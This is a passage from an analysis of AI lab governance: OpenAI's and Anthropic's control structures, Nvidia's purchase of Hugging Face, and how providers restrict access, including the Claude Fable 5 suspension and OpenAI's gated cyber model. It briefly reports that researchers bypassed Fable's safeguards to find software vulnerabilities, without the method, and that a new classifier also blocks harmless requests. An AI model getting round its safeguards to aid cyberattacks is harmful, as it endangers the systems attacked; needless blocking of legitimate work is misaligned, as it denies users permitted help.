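Microsoft's offer was credible because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that OpenAI used, so it could have set up a copy of the lab with most of the original staff. The board could have waited longer if it had had a few months' compute from another supplier and Microsoft had not held such a licence. American defence rules guard against this kind of dependence by requiring proxy companies to be able to operate without their parents. Microsoft had no votes, so a limit on its votes would have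 made no difference.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and with the interests of people whom its conduct affects. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. They could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation, and they agreed not to object in return for several commitments:

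- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers but is not one of its directors.
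- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

After the reorganisation, Microsoft had a slightly larger stake than the foundation but no right to appoint a director. OpenAI's outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board, however much of the company they buy.

The committee can stop one model without dismissing anyone, which the old board could not do in practice. Stopping a model would be less likely to set off a staff revolt than removing a popular chief executive. But the committee would still have to rely on OpenAI's employees to tell it what a model can do.

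The foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves, which is a weakness of the arrangement. When the reorganisation took effect, all of them except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Two directors on a board of about eight can ask questions and record objections, but they cannot outvote the others.

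The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. If the March 2026 funding reduced its stake to about 22%, the stake was worth about $187 billion at that valuation, and a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $19 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors may honestly believe that the money would do more good than a delay to a new model. The rule that they may consider only the mission when deciding safety matters excludes shareholders' profits, but not necessarily the foundation's own plans for the money.

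OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general have more legal force than a company's own promises, because attorneys general can take a charity to court and shareholders cannot vote to cancel that power. But the attorneys general depend on OpenAI for information, and their legal staff may struggle to judge a dispute over a model's safety tests.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but gives it no claim on profits. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust does not lose money if Anthropic delays a product.

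The other directors need the votes of ordinary shareholders and the founders. A company owned by seven co-founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders own only about 10% of Anthropic's capital. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can outvote all the other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

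| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Electing a majority of the board | The trust |
| Electing the remaining directors | The founders |
| General shareholder proposals | The founders |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Even that may not have been enough shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-member board in early October with one of the trust's four seats vacant. This left the trust's three directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trust can therefore lose its majority by leaving a seat empty, even if the rules stay the same.

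Two of the trust's appointees, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. A third, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, is lead independent director. Most of the board is independent under Nasdaq's rules, as are all members of the audit and pay committees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Nasdaq mainly tests for ties to the company and its managers. The trustees must have no financial interest, but this requirement does not apply to the directors they choose.

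Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may choose board candidates. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, and she is the chief executive's sister. The CFTC's 2010 proposal for clearing houses would have required their nominating committees to have an outside chair and a majority of outsiders. The trust can still make its own appointments, but a company insider helps select the candidates for the other seats.

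It is less clear how others could take the trust's power away. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentages. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed, so any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

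The listing also gave a vote to employees other than the founders, through Class E shares that can vote only on limited matters. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's charter gives staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 when they threatened to leave. Supporters could call this a safeguard against trustees who misuse their position, but it would empower the people with the most to lose, financially and professionally, from a decision to stop developing a model.

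The founders' special share is not permanent. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share, and this lasts 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would still appoint most directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer's efforts to replace them. Buyers of Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares would have votes by then, and those votes would count for more than they do now.

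Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to remove a director they oppose. In a crisis like OpenAI's, though, either could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff or hold back new chips. Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI was, because it uses several clouds and neither supplier has announced a licence as broad as Microsoft's. A second supplier would help only if it had enough spare capacity.

### The board committee in the White House accord

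On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on controlling very advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so the accord could change more at the other four signatories. A committee that hears directly from the auditor can learn of a problem that managers would rather not report. Its ability to act on the problem depends on who appoints its members and whether the full board can overrule them. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who is on the board from which the committee is drawn. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both run frontier models for millions of customers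 and own stakes in labs that did.

### Research on independent directors

Economists have studied independent directors for decades, almost always in for-profit companies. The main difficulty is separating cause from effect. Companies in trouble often add outsiders to their boards, so a simple comparison can make independent directors look harmful when the trouble led to their appointment.

Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) compared 934 large American companies over the decade to 1995 and found no evidence that more independent boards led to higher profits in the long run. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but they did not perform better afterwards.

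Independence has a clearer effect on dismissals. Michael Weisbach (1988) studied 367 listed American companies and found that chief executives were more likely to leave after poor results when outsiders held at least 60% of the board seats. Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis (2015) studied a change in the American exchanges' rules that forced some companies to adopt majority-independent boards and fully independent nominating committees. Those companies became more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Other companies already met the requirements, and comparing the two groups makes it more likely that the rule caused the difference. The finding also gives some reason to regret Anthropic's exemption for its nominating committee.

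Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) used the same reforms to study when outside directors help. Adding them improved results at companies that were easy to understand and worsened results at those that were hard to understand, judged partly by how many analysts followed a company and how much their forecasts differed. An AI lab is surely in the second group, since even its own researchers disagree about what a new model can do. This supports giving a safety committee its own technical staff and direct access to test results.

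Formal independence also means less when directors owe their seats to the person they supervise. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who had joined a board after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, boards paid the chief executive more and were less likely to dismiss him or her for poor results, even if the new directors were independent on paper. Of the six directors on OpenAI's board when the crisis began, only D'Angelo kept his seat throughout. Everyone who joined later knew what had happened to the directors who voted against Altman. The trust's power to appoint directors gives Anthropic some protection against this, as long as the trustees do not simply accept the managers' candidates.

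These findings apply only partly to directors with a public purpose. Researchers can check whether a board dismissed a chief executive after profits fell, because profits are published every quarter. There is no similar figure for the long-term benefit of humanity. If a safety committee delays a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody can easily tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or wasted six months. The research on dismissals suggests that independent directors can act on clear evidence of failure, but a lab's board may have to act before there is any.

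Denmark offers a closer comparison because charitable foundations control several of its largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Such stable control could help a lab resist pressure to release a model early. But these companies make beer and medicines under detailed public regulation, so the study offers little evidence about boards that must set their own safety limits. Foundations may replace managers less often because they are patient, or because they are slow to remove bad ones.

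Someone also has to be able to enforce the directors' duty to the public benefit. At an ordinary company, shareholders who lose money can sue or sell. At a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue the directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Amazon and Google easily meet that threshold at Anthropic, even with non-voting shares. To sue on that ground, a hospital that relies on Claude, or a member of the public who fears its misuse, would first have to buy Anthropic stock, either $2 million worth or enough to reach the threshold together with other shareholders.

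## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia, which owns minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, the main hub from which developers download AI models. Makers of competing chips also rely on the hub. The Justice Department is reportedly examining the purchase, and the Nvidia chief executive who agreed to it resigned in November.

### What Hugging Face hosts

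Hugging Face specialises in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model's page usually has the weights and a model card, which describes the model and explains how to run it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Over 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it.

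AI labs release models on Hugging Face's hub, cloud companies copy them for their own customers, and chip makers need the hub to carry instructions for their hardware. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, an open-source software library that loads a model with a few lines of code. The company's download software connects to Hugging Face's address unless the user changes a setting, according to *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze. Many programs therefore depend on the hub without their users knowing.

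Most Hugging Face users pay nothing. The company earns money mainly from private versions of the hub and from running customers' models on managed servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* says chip makers are among the organisations that buy Hugging Face's tools.

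### How a chip maker could favour its own products

Few people look through three million models, so the order of search results matters. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub. It could list them above similar models from Meta or Alibaba, or promote model versions that work best on its chips. Outsiders would struggle to prove it had done so, because a search operator has many legitimate reasons to change a ranking.

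A second opportunity is to make Nvidia chips the default. When a customer pays Hugging Face to run a model, the order page can preselect an Nvidia chip and put AMD's under "more options". The customer can still choose AMD, but many people accept the default. The two companies already had a commercial relationship of this kind in 2023, when Nvidia announced that Hugging Face would offer a training service on Nvidia's cloud.

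Nvidia could also affect how quickly software supports competing chips. If every new model ran on Nvidia's chips on the day of its release but on AMD's only six weeks later, AMD's customers would always be six weeks behind. AMD can write the missing code itself, since Hugging Face's library is open source, but Hugging Face's staff decide when to accept it.

Finally, Nvidia could learn about rivals' plans. Labs often show Hugging Face's engineers a model's code beforehand so that the library can run it on release day, and chip makers work with the engineers to support new hardware. Usage data is valuable too. Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did. The hub already publishes download counts, but not which company downloaded what.

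Nvidia has little reason to drive away other developers' models. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia expects open-weight models to become a core source of revenue as large customers such as OpenAI and Microsoft design their own chips. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argues that more competition among models and clouds would leave more of the profit for Nvidia. Nvidia would also benefit from steering users of those models towards its own hardware.

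The risk of losing Hugging Face's income would do little to deter Nvidia from biasing the hub in its own favour. Hugging Face takes in roughly $150 million a year (Estrada, 2026), equal to about 0.14% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October alone, which was $107.6 billion according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor*. Losing developers' trust would hurt Nvidia more, since it is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue for the hub's position. Nvidia's Justin Boitano said on a press call that the hub could grow only if developers trusted it to stay neutral, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. The need for that trust is a good reason to expect no open discrimination, but it is less reassuring about bias that developers would not notice.

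### The agreement and Nvidia's promises

The exact price is $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), which describes Nvidia's stock-market filing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

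Hugging Face had wanted to stay independent. In late 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Artificial Studio. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Huang in 2026 because he thought Hugging Face needed more resources. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's last funding round, so they will receive part of the purchase price.

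Huang promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on or deploy through Hugging Face, and that it would support models from every developer. In the filing, Nvidia also committed to keeping the platform open in line with its existing practices and to supporting other chip makers. These promises rule out a ban on AMD's chips. But in his announcement, Huang did not mention search rankings, default hardware or the use of customers' data.

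DW reports that Delangue told CNBC he wanted to run a neutral platform inside Nvidia. Asked about antitrust concerns, he replied that closed models behind APIs were the real concentration of power and that a stronger Hugging Face would compete with them. He may be right about the market for models, but his answer does not address competition between chip makers.

### The Justice Department's reported questions

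What is publicly known about the American review comes mostly from unnamed sources. In October 2026 Reuters cited two of them in an article republished by NDTV. They said Justice Department officials had asked:

- whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI
- how Nvidia might use the hub to harm rivals or gain leverage
- who Hugging Face's competitors are

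CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry but not these questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The Justice Department and Nvidia declined to comment. Officials routinely question companies about large mergers, so an inquiry does not mean the department will sue.

Reuters' sources also described a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct, which began under President Biden. Officials have reportedly asked whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. They have also examined its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access to that software too. A separate investigation of Nvidia by France's competition authority was almost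 complete in July 2026, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### After Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports. Kress had challenged some of Huang's large bets, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). The purchase is still going ahead as far as the public record shows. Nvidia's 17 November results again included the agreement, Ekonomist reports. Delangue said after the resignation that Hugging Face would keep working for open models, but Mint notes that the company gave no new details about the deal.

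Kress or a permanent successor could interpret Huang's promises more narrowly without breaking them. "Existing practices", for example, could mean how Hugging Face ranked models in September 2026, or only that it let everyone upload them.

One blogger predicted that Hugging Face would shut down if Huang lost his job and urged people to download models while they could. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!", according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Another blogger suggested in August that Nvidia might favour its own products in search results, but he had not observed this. In October Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, for violating its content policy. The publication that reported the removal found no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

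### The abandoned purchase of Arm

Nvidia has tried before to buy a neutral supplier that its competitors used. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to hundreds of companies, including Nvidia. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $40 billion and promised to keep licensing on neutral terms. Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained to regulators.

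The FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to weaken competitors, would see confidential information they had given Arm, and would discourage Arm from innovations that hurt Nvidia's business. British regulators had already considered Nvidia's offer to regulate its own conduct and found that this type of remedy would not resolve their concerns. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal on 7 February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges", according to noze. No court ruled on the FTC's arguments.

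The FTC's concern about confidential information applies to Hugging Face almost unchanged. Its concern about access is weaker, because a company that has built a processor on Arm's designs needs years to switch, whereas a developer can download a model from another site the same day. noze also points out that Arm's designs go into competitors' chips, while Hugging Face distributes the models that run on those chips.

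Arm listed on the Nasdaq in 2023. SoftBank kept about 90% of the shares, and several customers, including Nvidia, bought small stakes. Even so, Arm moved into its customers' business, saying in 2025 that it was investing in chips of its own. Regulators can stop one customer from buying a neutral supplier, but the supplier may still decide later to compete with its customers.

### Moving models to another host

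Defenders of the purchase can argue that Hugging Face has no real hold on its users, because anyone can copy an open-weight model and host it elsewhere if its licence allows. Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, already offers many of the same models. A developer can also direct Hugging Face's download software to another site by changing one setting.

The European Commission accepted a similar argument in 2018, when it approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a platform for sharing program code. It thought developers would switch to other platforms if Microsoft made GitHub less open. GitHub survived, but Artificial Studio notes that the purchase also led an enormous number of developers to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The threat of switching may therefore stop an owner from shutting out rivals, but not from steering users towards its own products.

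Someone who copies only a model's weights also loses the instructions and recommended settings published with them. noze gives the example of GLM-5.3, whose model card explains how to run the model on Ascend, a family of chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Compressed versions, which run on cheaper hardware, often come from other authors and are on separate pages. Users who leave Hugging Face would also give up its discussions, search, paid hosting and the chance to find new models in the same place as everyone else.

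One company can easily save copies of the five models its products need, as noze sensibly recommends. Those copies protect against the removal of existing models but not against biased rankings or slow support for new ones. Moving 18 million users to another host together is much harder, because labs normally release new models where most developers look for them, and developers look where most labs release them.

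### Five remedies compared

The remedies below could apply to this purchase separately or together. The table shows how far each would stop the four kinds of favouritism.

| Remedy | Ranking | Default hardware | Software support | Rivals' plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the purchase | Yes | Yes, except by contract | Yes, except by contract | Mostly |
| Cap Nvidia's stake at 20% | Mostly | Mostly, except by contract | Partly | Only without a board seat |
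| Majority of directors independent of Nvidia | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Information barrier | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Enforceable non-discrimination promise | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |

Blocking the purchase is the only remedy that would keep Nvidia from giving Hugging Face any orders. Even then, Nvidia could pay for a prominent place on the order page, and engineers would still tend to support its chips first because most users have them. Hugging Face would also need another way to fund its growth. It had other bidders, and Salesforce reportedly wanted to buy it, so a different owner might bring different conflicts. To block the purchase, the government would have to convince a court that it may substantially lessen competition. The government failed to do so in 2018, when it tried to stop the telecoms company AT&T from buying the media group Time Warner, which also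 supplied AT&T's competitors.

A 20% cap would turn the purchase into a minority investment. The $500 million that Hugging Face refused in 2025 would have bought about 7% at the reported valuation of $7 billion. A cap would not weaken Nvidia's incentive to favour itself. Suppose a biased ranking costs Hugging Face $50 million and earns Nvidia $100 million from extra chip sales. As sole owner, Nvidia gains a net $50 million. With a 20% stake, it bears only $10 million of the loss and gains a net $90 million. The cap protects against this because the other shareholders lose $40 million and can vote against the change. AMD and Intel, if they are among those shareholders, have an even stronger reason to object.

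Directors independent of Nvidia could insist on a published ranking policy and ask for regular tests of it. They would be less useful against a six-week delay in support for AMD's chips, which might result from dozens of small engineering decisions that never reach a board. A more basic problem is that, under Delaware law, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must generally run it for the parent's benefit. A director with no ties to Nvidia might therefore have to approve a default that helps Nvidia sell chips. Independent directors could better protect neutrality if Hugging Face's charter made it part of the company's purpose and Nvidia could not remove the directors or change the charter on its own.

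An information barrier would prohibit Hugging Face's staff from passing other companies' unreleased models, hardware plans and private usage data to Nvidia's chip and sales teams. FERC imposed a similar rule on electricity companies in Order 889. Nvidia has offered to improve the hub's infrastructure, so the barrier would have to cover computer systems as well as conversations. Otherwise, Nvidia's engineers might gain access to private files. The barrier would also need a waiting period for employees who move from Hugging Face to Nvidia's chip business.

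A non-discrimination promise would address ranking and defaults most directly, but someone other than Nvidia must be able to enforce it. A promise to Hugging Face would offer little protection once Nvidia owns the company. Investors might sue if Nvidia's filing was misleading, but AMD and ordinary developers could not easily use the filing to demand equal treatment. A court-approved settlement would be stronger, especially if an outside monitor could inspect changes to the ranking. Nvidia could also sign contracts with competing chip makers. In 2023, Nvidia supported Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard after Microsoft signed a similar contract, agreeing to put its games on Nvidia's streaming service for ten years.

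The promise would need precise terms. noze suggests three checks that outsiders can make in the software: whether users can still switch to another download site, whether the hub's interface stays compatible with existing libraries, and whether model cards can still contain instructions for any company's chips. A regulator could add a deadline for reviewing code from competing chip makers. It would be harder to require equally good support for competitors' chips. If Nvidia assigns fifty engineers to make models faster on its own chips, a neutrality rule probably would not oblige it to assign another fifty to AMD's.

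If the Justice Department allows the purchase, a court-enforced promise and an information barrier would together cover more of these risks than a new board would. Whether that is enough depends partly on how Nvidia has behaved elsewhere. The case for blocking the purchase would be much stronger if investigators find that Nvidia did reward customers with scarce chips for buying its other products.

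## How AI providers control access, compared with other critical infrastructure

American law generally lets compute providers and model hosts choose whom they serve, apart from antitrust and civil rights rules, so customers who want equal treatment may have to go to court. AMD might one day have to do this to get equal treatment on Hugging Face. Grid operators, clearing houses and telephone companies have less freedom to choose their customers. They also have fewer ways to treat customers differently, since none of them can examine one customer's requests and answer only some.

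### What a provider can do to a customer

A customer's software reaches a hosted model using a key, which is a code that identifies the account. The host can disable the key in seconds. Compute providers usually take longer to cut off access because customers reserve large numbers of chips by contract for months or years.

| Action | Compute provider | Model host with an API |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or cut off | Declines a contract, ends it or lets it expire | Disables the customer's key |
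| Delay | Gives new chips to other customers first | Gives new models to other customers first |
| Ration | Limits the number of chips | Limits requests per hour or week |
| Reprice | At renewal, or sooner for chips rented by the hour | Often at short notice |
| Lower quality | Supplies older chips or slower connections | Sends requests to a weaker model |
| Block a single request | Not normally | Yes |
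| Withdraw a model everywhere | No, unless it also hosts the model | Yes, within hours |

Lower quality is the hardest of these to prove. A lab that rents 8,000 chips can count them, but it may need weeks to discover that slow connections between them are delaying its training run. A host could send a tenth of a customer's requests to a cheaper model, and the customer might notice only that some answers had become worse.

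A customer that has downloaded its own copy of a model still needs chips to run it, so a compute provider can stop the customer from running it even when a model host cannot.

### What a provider can see

A compute provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From this it can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data. For example, a lab that runs 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at 40% of each chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Power use and network traffic also help distinguish training, which keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, from serving users, whose demand rises and falls during the day.

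The provider can't tell from these figures whether a model will diagnose cancer or write malicious software. Because it runs the machines, it often has the technical means to look further, but contracts, privacy law and encryption limit this.

A model host normally processes every request and answer in readable form, but it may not know who is asking. When a coding tool passes on a developer's request, the host can identify the tool's account but not necessarily the developer. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. An attacker can also divide a job among several accounts and hosts so that no single request looks dangerous.

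### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

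Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic disputes this. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

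Amazon supplies Anthropic's chips, sells its models, owns part of it and competes with it. These ties make Amazon's role in the suspension awkward, although as a shareholder and reseller it stood to lose money while Fable was unavailable.

Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost access along with everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that some customers' software automatically adopts a provider's latest model, so a company could have depended on Fable three days after its release without having chosen to. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so these customers had an alternative. Mondaq observes that, for European users, a foreign authority had removed the model without notice or recourse.

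On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed listed organisations to use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 organisations, all US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The department lifted its restrictions on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

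When Fable returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay with usage credits. Anthropic also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Within a month, customers had seen the model withdrawn, rationed and given a new price, and had individual requests blocked.

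The government's legal authority to restrict foreigners' access is doubtful. American export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users who send prompts receive only answers, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign labs gradually extract the technology by training their own models on those answers. But the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The essay also notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries but restricted almost all foreigners.

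A customer had filed a lawsuit by 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the department's export control agency told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The export control statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the company and its customers had little chance of a quick appeal.

### OpenAI and Cursor

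SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy the company behind the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. Until then, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained why it was cancelling its contract with Cursor. It said it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI lab, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI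 gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days.

The decision also helped OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with coding tools that include OpenAI's Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a way to compete. It adds that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. Cursor could no longer offer the models as part of its own service, while OpenAI would have a contract with each developer and could cut each one off separately.

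The 76 days suggest that OpenAI did not regard Cursor's existing access as an urgent danger. Its distrust could still be sincere, and a supplier that has caught a customer's new owner breaking its terms has a better reason to cut off access than one that merely dislikes competition. An outside reviewer could check whether OpenAI had offered stricter monitoring before cancelling, or had kept other customers with similar records, but nobody has that job. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf a year earlier over reports that OpenAI might buy it, so OpenAI has been on both sides of this kind of dispute.

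### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers before widening access for defenders.

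The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations and that it sees defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore decides which security firms receive a valuable tool first while trying to win customers in the same market.

OpenAI had already published some conditions for a related programme, Daybreak, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring, limit themselves to approved uses and sign legal statements. Individuals also need a physical security key. Approved users can join one of two tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the upper tier, completed 95% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber work. The company's general model completed 2% for users in the lower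 tier and 1.5% for everyone else.

Providers may also treat customers without special access differently from one another. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers higher risk, but its announcement does not explain how it assesses risk or how a customer can challenge the assessment. Its monitoring can pause a task in ChatGPT or stop a task run through the API, and OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cyber security.

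Providers also use price to select who gets access. OpenAI has set aside $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A strict equal-price rule, like the one Ramzanali's bill would set for cloud providers, could forbid that discount if it applied to models.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

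The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the standard terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

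Microsoft examined its own accounts, emails and other business records without reading the ministry's files. These records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that the ministry was using AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that keeps such commitments may learn of serious misuse only when someone outside the company reports it.

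The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. If the plan went ahead, Microsoft ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance. A customer that needs only storage can find another supplier fairly quickly, which protects it from unfair refusals but also makes justified refusals less effective.

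### The American export rule of November 2026

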